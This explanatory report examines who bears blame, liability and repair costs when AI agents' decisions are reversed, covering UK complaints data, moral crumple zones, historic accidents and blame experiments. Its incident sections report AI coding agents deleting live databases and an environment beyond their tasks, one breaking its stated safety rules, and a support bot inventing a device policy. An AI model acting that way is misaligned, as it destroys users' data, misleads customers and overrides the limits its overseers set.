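# Who absorbs responsibility when AI agent decisions are reversed

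## What happens when an AI agent's decision is reversed, and who is involved?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps itself. Banks, insurers, shops and software companies use agents to answer customers, approve payments, assess claims and change computer code. Some of the agents' decisions turn out to be wrong, and a member of staff, an ombudsman, a regulator or a judge reverses them. By then a customer may have gone weeks without money, an employee may have defended the decision on the phone, and the firm may have made the same mistake hundreds of times. The blame, the duty to explain, the legal liability and the cost can each fall on different people.

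### Recommendations, decisions and reversals

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study of whom people see as the cause of a harm, uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of agents as systems that carry out goal-directed actions in many domains with limited external control. *The Mills Review* (2026), Sheldon Mills's study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), puts more weight on tools, defining an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, acts on them with some autonomy and uses tools to reach specific goals. Mills warns that the term is now also applied to older rule-following software with little autonomy. In Mills's account, a real agent decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a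 human. By 2026 more than half of industry respondents were piloting or deploying such systems, mostly for limited uses and under human oversight, though the systems had barely appeared in industry surveys two years earlier.

When software only makes a recommendation, such as summarising a claim file and suggesting a refusal, an employee decides what to do next. A decision takes effect unless somebody stops or undoes it, as when an agent closes the claim, updates the customer's record and sends the letter. Between these, Mills describes five human roles, ranging from using AI as a tool, through approving what it has prepared, to only monitoring results afterwards.

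In practice, the line between recommending and deciding is less firm than the definitions suggest. If an employee approves every recommendation, the AI agent is in effect making the decisions, even if the formal process assigns them to the employee. Mills notes that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model.

A human reviewer overrides an agent by rejecting its recommendation before it takes effect, while a reversal undoes a decision the agent has already made. After an override, the customer may never learn that anything went wrong, but by the time a decision is reversed, someone has usually lived with the wrong outcome. Some decisions are easier to undo than others. A bank can pay a refused refund late, but it may struggle to recover money that an agent has sent to a stranger.

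### The people and firms around a decision

The deployer is the firm that uses the agent in its business. Several of its employees deal with any one decision. The operator runs or supervises the agent day to day. (Mills uses "operator" for anyone who works with AI as a tool.) The support worker talks to customers and often has to pass on the agent's decisions. The reviewer must approve or reject the agent's recommendations. A compliance officer checks that the firm follows its industry's rules. A manager senior to them can be made personally answerable for that part of the business under UK financial rules.

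The vendor that supplies the agent, or the model inside it, is outside the firm. Many of the firms that wrote to Mills said they expect to remain responsible for outcomes, even though they have little visibility into or control over the models they buy.

### Five routes to a reversal

The reviewer has the earliest chance to catch a bad decision. Mills names three places where a firm can put human control: approval before the agent acts, supervision while a workflow runs, or review by exception, where a person checks only selected cases. A correction made before the agent acts is an override. With supervision or review by exception, the agent's step may already have taken effect, so correcting it is a reversal, though perhaps one the customer never notices.

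If nobody inside the business catches the error, the customer has to complain, which means getting past the chatbot to a person. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or else call them back, as PYMNTS reported in *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

Once a complaint reaches the firm's complaints team, the customer has a fair chance of success. UK financial firms closed 1.72 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and upheld 55.54% of them, according to the FCA's *Aggregate complaints data 2025 H2* (2026). They paid £236 million in redress (money or other correction for people harmed by a wrong decision), an average of £215 per upheld complaint. These figures cover all complaints, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Not every upheld complaint is a reversal,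 since some will concern delay or rudeness.

A customer whom the firm turns down can appeal to an outside body, which for UK finance is the Financial Ombudsman Service. Parliament set it up as a free alternative to the courts. Its *How we resolve complaints* describes two stages. A case handler reads the papers from both sides and recommends an outcome, and most cases end there. If either side objects, an ombudsman reviews the whole complaint afresh and issues a final decision, which binds the firm if the customer accepts it. A customer who rejects it gets nothing from the ombudsman but may still sue. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, which may differ from what a court would decide on legal rules.

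The Financial Ombudsman Service received 110,500 complaints between April and September 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025 it upheld 27% of the cases it resolved, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS publishes quarterly complaints data* (2026). It counts a case as upheld only when the outcome changes in the complainant's favour. It received 47,300 new complaints in that quarter. If it closed about as many as it opened, it changed roughly 13,000 outcomes, while firms were upholding around 480,000 complaints a quarter. So most reversals happen inside firms and out of public view. The ombudsman, by contrast, publishes its final decisions with the customers' names removed.

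It is hard to know how many of these cases involve agents. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told Mills's review in February that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI, although about three-quarters of UK financial firms already used it. One possible reason is that customers cannot tell when an agent was involved, because a refusal letter need not mention one.

A regulator can deal with many decisions at once. For example, the FCA's car finance compensation scheme, explained for consumers in *Car finance claims* (2024), covers a large number of past agreements, although it has nothing to do with AI. The FCA also uses firms' complaints returns to look for problems with particular firms and products, so many individual reversals can lead to a regulatory case. Regulatory action probably matters more for agents than for human staff, since an agent can repeat one error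 across every account it handles.

The last route is court, where a customer can sue instead of accepting an ombudsman's decision. Neither side can appeal that decision merely because it disagrees, but either can ask a judge to review whether the ombudsman reached it lawfully and by a fair process. A vendor may also be sued. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case against Workday, an American maker of HR software, in which a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the company's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it.

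### Five things "responsibility" can mean

When people ask who was responsible for a reversed decision, they may mean any of several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of responsibility, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causing an outcome, having a role with duties attached, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. For reversals, it helps to expand the list to five by replacing the second sense with two specific duties, explaining the decision and repairing the damage, because these can fall to people who never meet.

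It takes little to count as a cause of an outcome. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. When an agent wrongly refuses a claim, the causes can include the agent, the operator who set its limits, the reviewer who approved the refusal and the vendor that built the model. The test does not rank these causes, and Porter and colleagues avoid the question of which mattered most.

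On their account, a person deserves moral blame only if they helped cause the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care others may expect. They exclude the AI system itself because it cannot choose to act differently. Sometimes no human seems to have had enough knowledge and control either, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. People may still blame someone, often the worker closest to the system, whom the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

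Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An agent's decision can come before several forums in turn, each wanting a different kind of explanation: the customer, the complaints team, the ombudsman and the regulator. The ombudsman has asked the FCA to set clear expectations that firms will give both the ombudsman and the consumer a clear rationale for AI's part in an outcome. An employee who saw only the word "declined" cannot give them that rationale.

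Legal liability means exposure to punishment, a court order or a bill for compensation. Porter and colleagues list causation among its necessary conditions, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, points out that someone can be vicariously responsible without contributing to the outcome. The usual case is an employer who is legally responsible for wrongs that employees commit in their work. The two positions are compatible if the causal condition applies to the employee, whose wrong the law then attributes to the employer.

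The party liable for a reversed decision does not necessarily bear all the cost and work of repairing it. Besides redress, UK banks pay the ombudsman £650 for each case after the first three, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). That is about three times the £215 that firms paid on the average complaint they upheld themselves. Someone must also find the other customers with the same problem, recalculate what the firm owes them, write to them and correct the agent, and staff who had no part in the decision may spend weeks on this.

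Bank loans show how responsibility can be split among several parties. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI in their jobs, five of them in banking. They distinguish authority, which belongs to whoever issues the decision, from accountability, which falls on whoever must justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences. In the banks, software approved or refused loans and staff told the customers. If a bank later reversed a refusal as a mistake, the software and the people who configured it would be among the causes, the banker at the desk would have to explain, the bank might owe compensation, and a back-office team would reopen the files. Whether anyone deserves blame would depend on who could have known about the mistake and could have stopped it, which these facts don't settle.

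People also distinguish between senses of responsibility. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), an experiment about bail decisions, participants assigned tasks, authority and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned cause, blame and liability about equally to both. The liability result may not carry over to banking. The researchers suspected that participants saw little need for compensation in a bail case, or thought that the court or the government owed it.

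### An invented example: the £600 refund

Payment disputes are common enough to be a useful test case. Fraud and scams were the main reason for complaints about current accounts, the largest product category among the 53,600 complaints the ombudsman received between April and June 2026, according to International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter* (2026). The ombudsman found that Monzo, a British digital bank, had made the wrong decision in 34% of the 3,372 fraud cases customers referred in one year, or more than 1,000 refusals, according to Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests*. These figures don't show whether AI agents were involved in the refusals.

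The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers.

1. A bank uses an AI agent, which it buys from a vendor, to handle disputed payments. A customer asks for the return of a £600 payment, and the agent refuses.
2. A support worker relays the refusal to the customer.
3. A reviewer, who must approve the refusal before it becomes final, confirms it in under a minute.
4. The customer goes to the ombudsman, who overturns the refusal.
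5. An audit of the agent's other decisions then finds 400 similar refusals. The redress for them comes to £240,000, an average of £600 each.

The vendor's annual fee is £100,000.

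## Why does blame tend to reach the worker nearest the system?

In the invented case of the £600 refund, the only decision by a named human in the bank's records is the reviewer's approval, which took under a minute. Other people had more influence over the outcome. Someone at the vendor built the agent, someone at the bank bought it and set its refund rules, and someone decided how many cases a reviewer should clear in a day. Their names aren't in the customer's file, so anyone who opens it to find out who made the mistake will find only the reviewer's name.

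In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names such workers after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, a person with limited control over a system takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

Blame tends to reach the worker nearest the system because laws and newspapers still treat that person as the one in charge, even though automation has moved much of the control to a machine, and so to the people who design, buy and maintain it. In American aviation, for example, a federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. The rule stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying, and courts have consistently upheld it.

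Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly in the American press, and did not examine legal liability. But she thinks these perceptions enter official reports and eventually the law.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

One of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The plant shut itself down, as designed. A valve then opened to relieve pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain out. The backup supply was blocked because a worker had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position.

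The operators now faced many alarms at once. They had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of it melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had switched off the pumps, but Elish points to other people who shaped what they did. The control room's designers had left out the most important measurement. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems at the plant, wrote that without human failures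 the accident would have been a minor incident.

### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. The plane also lost the protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling it.

One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the way out of a stall is to push it down. The other pilot tried to take over, but neither could feel through the Airbus controls what the other was doing. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on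 board.

French investigators blamed several factors, including the plane's feedback to the crew and the crew's training and responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN's story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish gives two reasons why the pilots were badly placed. First, the junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses. People lose skills when a machine does the work for them, and they are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, which engineers call the handoff problem. Second, regulators count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. By that standard the autopilot on Flight 447 did not malfunction, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that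 can have failed.

The French courts eventually took a different view. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court cleared both companies in April 2023, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). Airways reported that the court said the companies could have prevented the crash by acting sooner on known risks, including the icing and inadequate pilot training. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, or less than €1,000 per victim. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the litigation may not be over.

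The verdict supports Elish's reading of the accident, but it also shows that blame can shift over time. A criminal court held the companies responsible only after 17 years, long after the public had decided the pilots were to blame.

Sometimes blame goes to the manufacturer from the start. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed commands quickly, a software error made the machine release radiation while its display indicated that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests they did so because the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and because the technician had no way to notice the error apart from patients' reports of pain.

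When an AI agent's decision is reversed, it will always look as though the office worker who approved it could have stopped the error, because the firm hired that worker to notice errors. The worker is in a worse position than the technician in this respect.

### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel was employed to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

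Two months later the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, published its preliminary findings. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The evidence against the driver was serious too. Video showed her looking down just before the impact, and police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

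Elish published her paper before the case ended. In March 2019 Arizona prosecutors said they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with the victim's family for an undisclosed sum, ended its testing in Arizona and, in 2020, sold its self-driving division.

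The NTSB's final report named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing failures by Uber, including poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The company's decisions made it more likely that a bored driver would look away without anyone noticing, but only the driver got a criminal record.

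Elish chose these few famous accidents to illustrate an idea. They show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, which blame experiments can address more directly. The pattern also occurs without a dramatic accident. For years, Britain's Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters over shortfalls that came from its Horizon accounting software.

### The responsibility gap

The responsibility gap is a different worry, that nobody deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named it in 2004, in an argument about machines that keep learning after they leave the maker. Their behaviour changes in response to what they encounter, until neither the maker nor the operator can predict it, and then neither meets the usual conditions for blame. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

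*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) breaks those conditions down into knowledge, control and causal connection. In the refund case, each person seems to lack at least one. The reviewer helped cause the refusal but knew little about how the agent had reached it. The vendor knows the model but has never seen this customer's file. The manager set and controlled the refund rules but could not have predicted this refusal.

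Workflows with several steps make the problem worse. Suppose one agent summarises the customer's message, a second fetches the transactions, a third estimates the chance of fraud and a fourth applies the bank's policy. The summary leaves out a detail, so the fraud estimate is slightly too high, and the fourth agent correctly applies the policy to a wrong number. Everyone in charge of a step can show that it worked more or less as intended. Some writers call this a responsibility cascade, in which responsibility is spread over so many steps that none carries enough to matter. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) similarly argues that harm can emerge from the combined behaviour of agents without any single identifiable decision behind it, and proposes recording where each part of the outcome came from.

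A human approval at the end may not help much. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes software teams in which agents write changes, automated checks test some of their properties and human reviewers formally approve them. The number of changes grows, but the reviewers' time and attention do not. For example, a reviewer with seven working hours could give seven minutes to each of 60 decisions, but only 42 seconds to each of 600. The approval would look the same in both cases, even though the reviewer would probably understand very little of the 600. More automated checks can make this worse, since they encourage reviewers to rely on a pass mark instead of reading the changes themselves. The paper recommends that firms make someone answerable for whole batches of decisions, or for the system, rather than rely on responsibility for each decision.

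### Too much blame, or none?

Elish argues that one person carries too much blame, and Matthias argues that nobody deserves any. These claims only partly conflict, because Matthias asked whom it would be fair to blame and Elish asked whom people do blame. Both can be right about the same accident, since the public may still want a culprit when nobody meets the conditions for blame, and the nearest worker is the obvious candidate. Elish takes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum four reasons why computer systems create gaps in accountability: many people contribute, everyone expects bugs, it is easy to blame the computer, and firms own software without accepting liability for it. In her view, the moral crumple zone describes who absorbs the responsibility once these gaps exist, not why they exist.

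Elish and Matthias disagree about the people further from the accident. Elish thinks designers, managers and regulators often had at least as much control as the operator. If so, someone is to blame, but the blame has gone to the wrong person. Matthias argues that those people may also be unable to foresee what a learning system will do. Llorca Albareda (2025) is closer to Elish, arguing in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap reduces to the older problems of many hands and of how groups act.

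The disagreement affects how responsibility should be assigned. If blame is misdirected, a firm should investigate further up the organisation until it finds who had control. If the gap is real, the investigation will find nobody, so someone has to allocate responsibility by rule in advance. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes furthest, suggesting that the law could sanction the AI itself where it has no identifiable owner.

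For agents inside firms, the responsibility gap looks smaller than Matthias's argument implies. Someone at the bank could have predicted that the agent would wrongly refuse some customers, even if not this one, and could have checked a sample of refusals each week. Blame doesn't usually require more foresight than that. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame even though he couldn't know which child would step out. The gap is harder to dismiss when errors cascade, because in a long workflow a firm may know that errors will happen and still be unable to find out where a particular one began.

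### But some operators are negligent

One objection to Elish is that some operators are at fault. If the police account is right, the safety driver in Tempe was watching television when her job was to watch the road. Many other safety drivers did the same dull job without killing anyone. If every careless worker can blame the system, calling a worker careless no longer means much, and workers lose an incentive to pay attention.

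Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island undoubtedly led to the accident and made it worse, and she calls it reasonable to hold humans accountable. She objects to how much blame operators receive, because an operator who deserves some blame can also be given the share that belongs to people who had more control.

Drawing on decades of research into disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that investigators should generally assume that a system's operators acted in good faith on the information they had. Accidents often have no single root cause, such as one operator's mistake, and can happen even when every component works to its specification. Kroll and colleagues also think that much current work on AI safety pushes responsibility down to front-line developers and users. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots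 could not guard against a hazard in a new subsystem because nobody had told them how it differed from the version on an earlier aircraft.

It is sensible to start an investigation by assuming good faith, but that assumption can't decide the outcome. A useful test is whether another competent person in the same job, with the same information and time, would probably have made the same mistake. Any reviewer with 42 seconds per case will miss errors, so blaming one of them achieves little. A reviewer who had seven minutes, the full file and a clear on-screen warning, and still approved the refusal, has much less of an excuse. The Tempe driver probably fails this test, though Uber could have predicted that people get distracted when they watch a car drive itself.

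### Amazon and its Kiro coding agent

Three recent cases involve AI agents in the sense used here, though the facts of the first are partly in dispute. In mid-December 2025 a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The changes did not require a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

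Amazon rejected the newspaper's account in a public statement. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries.

Employees also told the Financial Times that another of Amazon's AI tools had caused an earlier outage. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

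Amazon's and its employees' accounts of the December outage, however, are mostly compatible. An agent using an engineer's permissions deleted something, and the engineer had more permissions than Amazon expected. Amazon calls this user error because a human's access was set up wrongly, while its employees call it foreseeable because the company had let an agent use that access without a second check. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to prefer its own description, though that description may still be correct.

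Amazon's shopping site suffered outages in March 2026. Internal documents for a meeting about them had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to reports summarised in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). In its second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but admitted that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

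Amazon did not name or publicly punish any engineer, so this was a mild crumple zone. Still, the company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to the Financial Times. The term "user error" puts the blame on an engineer who did what the company asked, with permissions the company allowed.

Amazon did not say who restored the service in December, but its own engineers presumably did. Customers in the affected region could not use a billing tool for 13 hours. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That should prevent some accidents, but it also means another employee's approval will be on record when the next one happens.

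Senior engineers may carry much of this repair work elsewhere too. In a 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, nearly 30% of them said that fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers, Nolan reported.

Contracts can also make the worker nearest the system responsible. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service of AI coding tools and found that they treat whatever the agent does as an extension of the user's intent, so the user is responsible for the result however much the agent did alone.

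### PocketOS and the deleted database

In late April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the real data. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account the AI Incident Database has archived.

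Nobody could have intervened in nine seconds. An essay on AIhub lists such speed among the reasons human oversight fails, because autonomous systems act before a person can step in. Any effective control, such as a limit on what the agent's credentials could delete, had to be in place beforehand.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and an industry that he thought markets safety faster than it builds it. The "confession" was the agent's reply when asked to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules the agent had broken. Such text is weak evidence of why a model acted as it did, so TechYes (2026) advised caution about the details in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. The agent had also used an access token, a digital key, that was more powerful than PocketOS had realised.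 PocketOS therefore had some control, although Railway had designed the token's permissions.

PocketOS went through a 30-hour crisis, and its car-rental customers had to reconstruct months of booking records by hand, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. These firms did much of the repair work even though they had not chosen the agent. Railway later helped recover the data and improve the safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

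A similar accident a few weeks earlier had led to the opposite verdict. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when a small setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to delete a live database holding years of course data. AWS support staff helped him restore it. Nolan reported that Grigorev blamed himself, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the checks that would have stopped the deletion.

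Crane and Grigorev both let an agent act with the power to delete live data. Crane blamed the vendors and Grigorev blamed himself, so the facts alone do not determine who gets blamed. Blame also depends on who writes the account. Crane and Grigorev each wrote their own, but at a large firm the employer usually writes it, and the operator may have no chance to reply.

### The support bot that invented a policy

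Cursor, the company behind the coding tool in the PocketOS case, had trouble with its own AI support bot a year earlier. In April 2025, some customers found that the software logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them emailed support, and the bot, signing as "Sam", replied with a made-up policy that limited each subscription to one device as a security measure.

The customer posted the reply on Reddit, and other users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, corrected the answer there himself. He wrote that customers were free to use several machines, that the reply had come from an AI bot, and that a recent security change might have caused the logouts. He apologised, said the company had refunded the customer, and promised to label AI replies to support emails. Air Canada, by contrast, had argued before a Canadian tribunal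 that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger.

Customers who had planned around a false rule bore the consequences, as did Cursor, which lost subscriptions. No employee took the blame, probably because the bot was doing a support worker's job and replied directly to customers. If a support worker had copied the bot's answer into an email and signed it, the company could more easily have explained the error as a staff mistake.

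## Whom do people blame when a human and an AI err together?

Famous accidents show that the person nearest the machine can get the blame, but not whether the machine made the difference. The same worker might have been blamed just as much after working with a careless colleague. Experiments can separate the two possibilities. Researchers write two versions of a short story about a mistake, called a vignette. In one version an employee worked with an AI, and in the other with another person. The researchers randomly assign each reader one version, so a consistent difference in readers' answers about blame must come from the AI.

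One might expect the AI to get more of the blame, because people distrust algorithms, especially after a mistake, and most would rather blame something other than themselves. Several experiments from 2026 address this question, and their results appear at first to conflict.

### Four experiments on a bank's lending team

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 native English speakers from Prolific, an online research panel. In every vignette, a person works in a team of two with either an AI system or a human colleague, processing loan applications at a bank. An internal investigation finds that the team made a mistake, but the story doesn't show which member made it.

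Participants then divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. Higher numbers assigned more responsibility to one human (the participant or an employee in the story) and less to the teammate. Since the story doesn't indicate who was more responsible, an impartial reader would leave the slider near 50.

| Participants in the experiment | Human whose share they set | The team's mistake | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
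|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 602 | An employee | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 602 (same experiment) | An employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 296 | Themselves | Loans that clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 601 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 601 (same experiment) | An employee, "Jo" | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |

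The human's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate in every comparison. (The paper's overview gives 14 points for the falsified finances, but the averages in its results section imply 13.) The gap was smallest among the 302, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread), and was barely statistically significant. The other gaps were larger and much clearer.

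The seriousness of the mistake hardly mattered. The human's share was about 65 both for falsifying clients' finances and for mixing up file numbers, which only made another team work overtime. More surprisingly, people gave themselves less than half of the responsibility when they imagined working with a colleague, but 7 to 10 points more when they imagined working with an AI, although nothing in the story suggested they had done anything wrong.

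### Why an AI teammate might make the human look guiltier

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference in blame to autonomy. People usually blame an employee who followed orders less than one who acted freely. An AI seems to work within instructions, guardrails and a narrow role, so readers treat it somewhat like the employee who followed orders. They see the human as the one who was free to question or overrule the result.

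The experiment with 602 participants supports this. After dividing the responsibility, participants rated which team member had more autonomy. They rated the human's autonomy at about 70 when the teammate was an AI and about 53 when the teammate was another human. Having an AI teammate raised the human's share of responsibility by 12.2 points, and in the statistical analysis the autonomy ratings accounted for 5.3 of those points, a little under half.

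The researchers also tested two rival explanations and found no support for either. The first was that employees who fear that AI will replace them accept blame to prove that they matter. But the 296 participants who answered questions about threats to their self-worth felt no more threatened with an AI teammate than with a colleague, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. The second was that readers refuse to blame something without a mind. Participants in the experiment with "Jo" did rate the AI lower on abilities such as telling right from wrong and understanding feelings, but those ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

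The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. That left them more room to choose, even unintentionally, an analysis that supported their hypotheses. This is less of a concern than it would be for a single experiment, because the same pattern appeared in four separate samples and the data are public.

The evidence is weaker for the mechanism than for the effect. The researchers measured how autonomous the AI seemed but did not vary it, and they asked about autonomy after asking about responsibility. Some participants may have called the human more autonomous because they had just held the human responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when a firm gives its AI broad authority to make decisions, as firms are starting to do with agents.

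### An AI employee on the org chart

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in the other direction, from the human to the AI. The team included Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their firm already listed AI agents on its organisational charts. About a week later, 857 of these managers took part in a preregistered experiment, and the researchers analysed responses from the 813 who passed an attention check.

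Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, either job descriptions or budgets. The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers described their author in three ways:

- an AI tool that the manager had used
- an AI employee named ALEX-3, who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's chart
- a human employee named Alex, in the same position

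Afterwards the managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system and the firm's leadership. They could also ask for someone else to review the documents. To make this a real choice, the researchers paid managers who requested a review after catching fewer than half of the errors and penalised those who requested one after catching most of them.

*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, BCG's press account of the results, reports that managers who thought an AI employee had done the work found 18% fewer errors, and that their own accountability fell by 9 percentage points while the AI's rose by 8. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the effect as general.

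For the whole sample, though, Wiles and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any main outcome. Krass reported this result in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* notes that the label "barely" changed anything for most managers.

Among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organization charts, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool cut the manager's own share of the blame from 51 points to about 42 and raised the AI's from 19 to about 27. Their accuracy score, which combines how many errors they found with how many of their flags were correct, fell by 16%. The proportion asking for another review rose from 50% to about 72%. Among the other managers, the label changed the manager's share by half a point and the AI's by less than two points.

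So BCG's numbers are about right for a minority of managers but wrong for managers in general. Even for the minority, they are uncertain. If 23% of the final sample worked at firms with agents on the chart, the group had about 190 managers, or about 60 for each description. The fall in error-catching and the rise in requests for review were statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, but the shift in accountability was significant only at the looser 10% level.

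Another limitation is that the researchers randomized which description each manager read, but not where the manager worked. Firms that put agents on their charts are larger and more often in technology or finance. The researchers found that firm size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern, but other differences, such as how closely these firms supervise their staff, could still matter.

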